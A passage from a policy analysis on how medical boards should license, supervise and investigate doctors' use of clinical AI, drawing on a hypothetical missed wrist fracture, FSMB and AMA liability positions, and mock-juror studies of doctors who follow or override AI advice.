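| **Cicero Institute** | Hold a state medical licence and oversee scope, safety, referrals and quality | The licensed company, with a limit on some damages during the provisional period |
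| **AMA** | Judge whether the evidence justifies the agent's authority | Several parties, but not the software as a licensed physician |
| **FSMB** | Understand the tools they use, under the 2024 policy; the workgroup is considering further qualifications | The physician, under the 2024 policy |
| **Public Citizen** | Review each patient's circumstances and record any override | A licensed clinician |

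Bressman's division of responsibility, from Medical Dialogues' *From software to practitioner*, gives developers a reason to test their software well, but much would depend on where the boundary between high and low risk is drawn. Renewing lisinopril is low-risk for most patients but high-risk for someone who has just started spironolactone. If the AI doesn't know about the second drug, the clinician and the developer could each argue that the other was responsible.

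None of these plans sets a test for the supervisor. The Cicero Institute's definition of a Medical Director, the physician who would oversee the company's AI, requires a licence in good standing but no knowledge of AI. The company would also choose its own Medical Director, who might hesitate to stop a profitable service.

### Whether licensing the AI removes the need for a competent supervisor

The argument that it does is stronger than it may sound. Doctors usually prescribe without another doctor checking, because their licence is evidence that they can work alone. If an AI has passed equally demanding tests, checking each of its decisions might waste time or make care worse. In the dermatology study described earlier, doctors' final answers were less accurate than the AI's. Making the developer liable could also be fairer than blaming a doctor who never saw the case.

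A licence could therefore remove the need for a doctor to check each decision, but somebody would still have to choose the patients, receive the referrals and recognise a wrong renewal in an audit. In the Utah pilot, the decision to let the AI work alone depends on doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class. If those doctors are poor at noticing the AI's errors, the state may approve a system that isn't ready.

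Even licensed doctors work under some supervision. Pharmacists query their prescriptions, colleagues see their patients and nurses notice when something looks wrong. An AI service that a patient uses alone at home may lack several of these checks, although a pharmacist can still query its prescriptions.

An AI that overlooks spironolactone can also make the same mistake in every clinic that uses it, starting on the day of an update, whereas a doctor who forgets about the drug harms only some of their own patients. The licence would describe the version that passed the test, so somebody has to notice if an updated version behaves differently.

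Autonomous AI would probably need fewer supervisors than per-case review, but each supervisor's decisions would affect more cases. In the earlier example, one doctor's decision about the AI's scope affects 10,000 renewals a month. That doctor needs the clinical knowledge to recognise a bad prescription and enough statistics to know what an audit of 300 cases can miss. Most doctors have never had to combine the two, and an ordinary medical licence doesn't show that they can.

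A board could test this by giving candidates six months of invented records from a renewal service that develops a fault in the fourth month, such as a lost connection to the laboratory. Candidates would set the service's scope, choose which cases to audit and decide whether to stop the service. The examiner would count how many patients received a wrong renewal before the candidate acted, and how many went without their medicine because the candidate stopped a service that was working properly.

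## How a board should investigate harm from an AI-assisted decision

When a patient is harmed after a doctor has used AI, a medical board has to decide whether the doctor was at fault. The outcome alone is a poor guide, because a patient can do badly even when the doctor and the AI were both right.

Boards also have few precedents. Santangelo and colleagues found little published evidence on AI-related litigation in obstetrics and gynaecology, so they based their liability scenarios on legal reasoning instead of decided cases. It is unclear whether any US board has disciplined a doctor for how they supervised an AI's clinical output. Such a case might be hard to find because the board could have recorded it as ordinary negligence or poor record-keeping.

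### The order of the inquiry

Suppose a 24-year-old woman falls on her hand, breaks her scaphoid and goes to an emergency department that uses the hypothetical fracture tool described earlier. The bone never heals properly, and a year later she complains to the board about her stiff, painful wrist.

The board should find out what the tool did before it judges the doctor. Investigators who start with the doctor's decision already know that the bone was broken, and the fracture may look much more obvious to them than it did to the doctor that evening.

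The board needs the AI's output, any score or alert, and the times when these appeared and when the doctor opened them. If the doctor sent the patient home at 21:00 and the tool marked the X-ray at 21:04, the output played no part in that decision. Santangelo and colleagues want logs from different systems to share a synchronised clock, since a difference of a few minutes could reverse the apparent order of events. They also want to know what data the tool received and whether any were missing.

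The board should find out which version of the software the doctor used, because the current version may give a different answer for the same X-ray. If the hospital has kept the old version, it can run the X-ray through that one instead. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the only reliable evidence is a saved copy of what the doctor typed and what the model replied.

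**The board should check whether the patient fell within the tool's intended use.** She was 24, an adult, so the tool was suitable for someone her age. But if it was meant only to sort the radiologist's queue, nobody had validated it for deciding who could go home. The board should ask whether the doctor misused it on their own initiative or was following the hospital's instructions.

The board should check what training the doctor had on this tool, whether anyone had told them that it often misses scaphoid fractures, and what they wrote down after examining the wrist. A credential for the tool, as proposed for surgeons, would help show what the doctor had learned. The board should also check the edit history of the notes, because a reason added after the complaint is much weaker evidence than one recorded on the evening of the examination.

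The board should find out how much time the doctor had. Santangelo and colleagues consider human control of an AI meaningful only if the person has enough competence, time, information and authority, and an effective alternative to following the output. If the doctor had 40 seconds per X-ray and no colleague to ask, the board should look at how the hospital organised the work.

**What a competent colleague would have done.** The board could give the case to ten emergency doctors, with the same X-ray, notes, AI output and time limit. It should mix the case with others and not reveal the outcome. If eight splint the wrist, the doctor's failure to do so looks like a lapse. With only ten reviewers, though, the true share of doctors who would splint it could be from 44% to 97%. If only two do, the board can hardly call this doctor incompetent, even if it decides that the whole profession needs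 better training.

### The FSMB rule on giving a reason

FSMB's 2024 policy expects a doctor to have a reason for following an AI's recommendation or departing from it. A doctor who follows the recommendation must also record how they used the output. If they depart from it, they must be prepared to defend the decision if the patient does badly, and their reason should generally be that following the AI would have fallen below the standard of care.

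The rule's main strength is that the board judges the decision instead of the result. It also works well when the doctor has evidence of their own. For example, a doctor can answer fully by saying, "The tool marked nothing, but she was tender over the scaphoid, so I splinted it."

The rule is harder to apply when the system is opaque, because a doctor who has to explain the output may invent a plausible reason. The board will learn more by asking which of the patient's findings supported the output and which contradicted it.

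A doctor might defend following a wrong output by saying that the tool is right more often than they are. If a fracture tool is right about 97% of X-rays and the doctor about 90%, following the tool is a rational policy and might even produce the best results on average. But the same reason applies to every patient, so it would excuse a doctor who never looked at an X-ray. FSMB treats a failure to apply human judgement to any output as a breach of professional duty. A sensible compromise would be for the board to accept the tool's record as a reason if the doctor had also checked that the tool was intended for patients like this one and that nothing in the examination contradicted the output.

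The policy could also discourage reasonable departures from the AI's recommendation. Two treatments may both meet the standard of care, with the AI recommending one and the patient preferring the other. The word "generally" allows the doctor to follow the patient's choice, and boards should say explicitly that the patient's preference is a good enough reason.

### One case in four versions

The woman has the same broken bone and the same stiff wrist in each version below. Only the tool's output and the doctor's response differ:

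| | Doctor followed the output | Doctor overrode the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right: it marked the fracture** | Splinted the wrist. Probably bad luck. | Sent her home without a splint. Incompetence, unless the doctor had good evidence. |
| **AI wrong: it marked nothing** | Sent her home without a splint. Could be the doctor, the hospital, the developer or bad luck. | Splinted the wrist. Probably bad luck, and the doctor caught the error. |

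#### The AI marked the fracture and the doctor splinted it

Some scaphoid fractures fail to heal even with prompt treatment. If the splint and follow-up were adequate, the harm was bad luck. The doctor may still have clicked "agree" without looking at the X-ray, which would breach the FSMB rule but would not have caused this injury. In that case, the board could respond with advice or training.

#### The AI marked the fracture and the doctor overrode it

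A doctor who dismissed the mark without examining the wrist was incompetent, at least on that occasion. But dismissing the mark may have been reasonable, though wrong, if the doctor pressed on the scaphoid, found no tenderness, knew that the tool often mistakes old fractures for new ones, recorded all this, and arranged a second look.

The hospital may also be to blame. If most of the tool's marks are false alarms and the hospital does nothing about it, staff will learn to ignore them.

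#### The AI missed the fracture and the doctor agreed

This version needs the most investigation. If the woman was tender over the scaphoid, a competent doctor would have treated the wrist as possibly broken whatever the tool showed. If she wasn't tender there and the break was invisible on the X-ray, most colleagues would probably have sent her home too, and the harm was bad luck.

The tool may have become worse after an update two weeks earlier. The developer is at fault if it knew and did not warn the hospital, and the hospital is at fault if it received the warning and did not pass it on. A doctor who never examined the wrist would still be at fault in either case, since more than one party can be at fault for the same injury.

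#### The AI missed the fracture and the doctor splinted it anyway

The doctor supervised the AI properly, even though the bone failed to heal. The only doubt is whether they splint every wrist, in which case they would have been right by chance. The hospital should still report the AI's missed fracture to the developer.

#### What one mistake says about a doctor

A single missed error is weak evidence that a doctor is a poor supervisor. Suppose that one doctor in ten is a poor supervisor, and that poor supervisors miss 50% of an AI's errors while good ones miss 20%. If 100 doctors each reviewed one AI error, on average 5 of the 10 poor supervisors and 18 of the 90 good ones would miss it. So only 5 of the 23 doctors who missed an error, or about 22%, would be poor supervisors.

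To find out, the board could review how the doctor handled the tool's other wrong outputs, or ask the doctor to take a seeded-error test. Some failures are serious enough on their own, such as discharging an injured patient without examining her.

### How jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Experiments suggest that people judge a doctor partly by whether the AI agreed. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors stood in for the independent medical experts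 whose opinions often decide such cases in German courts.

Each participant read one of four versions of a story about Ella, a patient with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, and her doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Ella was harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups their average ratings by the dose Ella received:

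| Dose the doctor gave | What the AI recommended | US adults | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| **Standard** | Non-standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| **Non-standard** | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| **Non-standard** | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

US adults rated a doctor's choice of dose 0.42 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended the same dose, whether or not that dose was standard. German doctors rated a non-standard dose 0.76 points more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's agreement had no statistically significant effect on how they rated the standard dose.

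The German doctors are probably the best guide to how a medical board might react, because most board members are doctors. But the German doctors came from only four academic hospitals, and US boards may think differently. Average ratings were above the midpoint in every version, so participants did not generally regard rejecting the AI as unreasonable.

#### When the AI sees what a radiologist missed

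A radiologist who disagrees with an AI may face greater legal liability. A team including Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other, a missed abnormality in the chest delayed treatment and the patient died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, one of which left out AI.

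AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more likely to blame a radiologist for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it, but that telling them the AI's error rates reduced this effect. According to Penn State, jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable when the AI had agreed with the radiologist than when it had disagreed.

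A follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gave 282 mock jurors a similar case about a missed brain bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, both before and after. Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once. AJMC (2026), a medical news site, notes that reading twice might not protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

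#### The incentive this creates

A doctor who wants to avoid being sued has a reason to go along with the AI. The doctor has some protection if both are wrong, but will look worse for overriding a correct output than for making the same mistake without an AI. This incentive may prevent some mistaken overrides, but it also discourages doctors from correcting the AI's errors, which is their job as supervisors.

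Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading twice, once before seeing the AI's output and once after, takes longer but should reduce liability, and that each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower liability. A hospital might therefore adopt double reading for its effect on jurors, although the trial by Everett's team found no clear gain in accuracy when doctors went first. The first reading also leaves a useful record of what the doctor thought before seeing the output.

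Board members could be influenced in the same way jurors are. Before deciding, they should see how often the tool raises false alarms and misses fractures at that hospital. The board could also ask a few of its reviewers to judge the case without seeing the AI's output. If most of them would have made the doctor's decision, the AI's different output is weaker evidence against the doctor than it first appears.

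### Who should take the blame

Many doctors fear being blamed for errors they had no realistic chance of detecting. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports two examples. An AI might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may be unable to check what data it received. A triage system might also misjudge how ill a patient is without the attending doctor ever knowing.

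Contracts that protect developers from liability can make this worse, because they give developers less financial reason to fix errors that doctors cannot catch. Bettelheim reports that the developer in an Alabama wrongful-death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026) criticises terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes onto the clinician's licence.

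The usual reply is that someone has to answer to the patient. An injured patient should not have to work out whether a doctor, a hospital or a software company was responsible before anyone explains what happened. Doctors' representatives accept much of this. Under a framework the AMA produced with the Digital Medicine Society in August 2026, physicians remain responsible for weighing the evidence and making decisions that suit each patient. Medical Economics reports that one speaker at an AMA panel called doctors "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes" but wanted developers to be required to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

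A doctor can be answerable to a patient without being at fault. Even if the error was undetectable, the doctor should explain what happened, arrange further treatment and cooperate with the investigation. The board should discipline the doctor only for something that a competent doctor could have done differently, even though it has no power over the AI's developers and the doctor is the only person it can punish.

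#### The AMA's liability framework

In an October 2026 issue brief, the AMA gave physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct duties, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*. Vaidya reports that the AMA also argued that doctors should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and use is outside their control. The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, reports Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Such clauses can require a customer to cover the vendor's losses.

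In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended. It also wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation requires doctors to use a tool and the tool causes harm, the AMA wants the organisation held responsible.

The last proposal is fair, since a doctor who cannot refuse a tool has little control over the risk. Protecting doctors because they used a tool "as intended" is harder to justify. The doctor who sent the woman home might have used the fracture tool on the right kind of patient and still ignored her tender wrist. A better law would protect doctors only if they had also responded competently to the output. The AMA represents doctors, so its proposal is unsurprisingly generous to them. Protection from lawsuits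 would not necessarily stop a board from acting on the doctor's licence.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to hold the producer liable for harm from software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove that the product was defective or that it caused the harm, courts can presume it. National law still decides whether the doctor or hospital was at fault.

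### What records the board needs

Most of this inquiry is impossible without good records. FSMB wants developers to design tools that boards can audit, so that a board can judge whether a doctor who relied on an output departed from the standard of care. For the woman with the broken wrist, the board would need:

- the original X-ray and everything else the tool received
- the output as the doctor saw it, with the software version and alert threshold
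- the times when the output appeared, the doctor opened it and the patient left
- the doctor's notes, with their edit history
- training records and any warnings about the tool
- the doctor's workload that evening
- the tool's recent error rates in that hospital

Santangelo and colleagues recommend keeping clinically relevant prompts and answers from a language model. They also warn against using logs to monitor staff indiscriminately. A doctor who expects a manager to question every override may stop overriding the AI, so hospitals should limit who can see individual records and for what purpose.

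Hospitals also have to keep the records long enough. From August 2028, the EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the automatic logs of AI medical devices for at least six months. The woman complained after a year, and a hospital that kept only the minimum would have deleted the log by then. A safer rule would be to keep the log of any output that influenced care for as long as the patient's medical record.

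If the hospital never kept a log, the board should not hold this against the doctor. It has more reason to fault a doctor who failed to write down their own examination.

### Choosing a remedy

The remedy should match the reason for the failure. A doctor who did not know that the tool misses scaphoid fractures needs practice on its errors, followed by a seeded-error test. If the doctor does not know how to examine a wrist, they need clinical retraining rather than another course on AI.

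The board could also restrict the doctor's practice, for example by requiring a colleague to confirm each decision to send home a patient with a wrist injury. But banning the doctor from using the tool could harm patients if the tool catches fractures that the doctor misses.

Fines, suspension and loss of the licence are appropriate for doctors who knew they were acting wrongly, for example by repeatedly accepting outputs without examining patients, ignoring earlier warnings, or altering the notes after a complaint. If the hospital or developer was at fault, the board should close the case against the doctor and send its findings to whoever regulates the hospital or the device.

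### Using the findings to improve the standard

Each investigation can also help other doctors learn. The board should publish the tool's name and version and the type of error, without identifying the patient or the doctor. Hospitals could add the error to the list of documented failures, and examiners could use a similar case in the seeded-error test. If most of the ten reviewers missed the error too, hospitals need another safeguard, such as a second X-ray for every patient whose wrist still hurts after ten days.

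Complaints reveal only some errors, because many patients never learn that AI was used in their care. A resolution before the AMA (2026) proposes regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations since the last meeting, including any delayed consequences of earlier care. This would catch problems that no patient complains about, but a department with 300 AI outputs each working day would have about 6,000 to discuss every month. It could instead review every known injury, the cases where the doctor and the AI disagreed, and a random sample of the rest.

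State boards should also share their findings, perhaps through FSMB, because complaints in several states about the same version of a tool may point to a software fault that no single board could detect.
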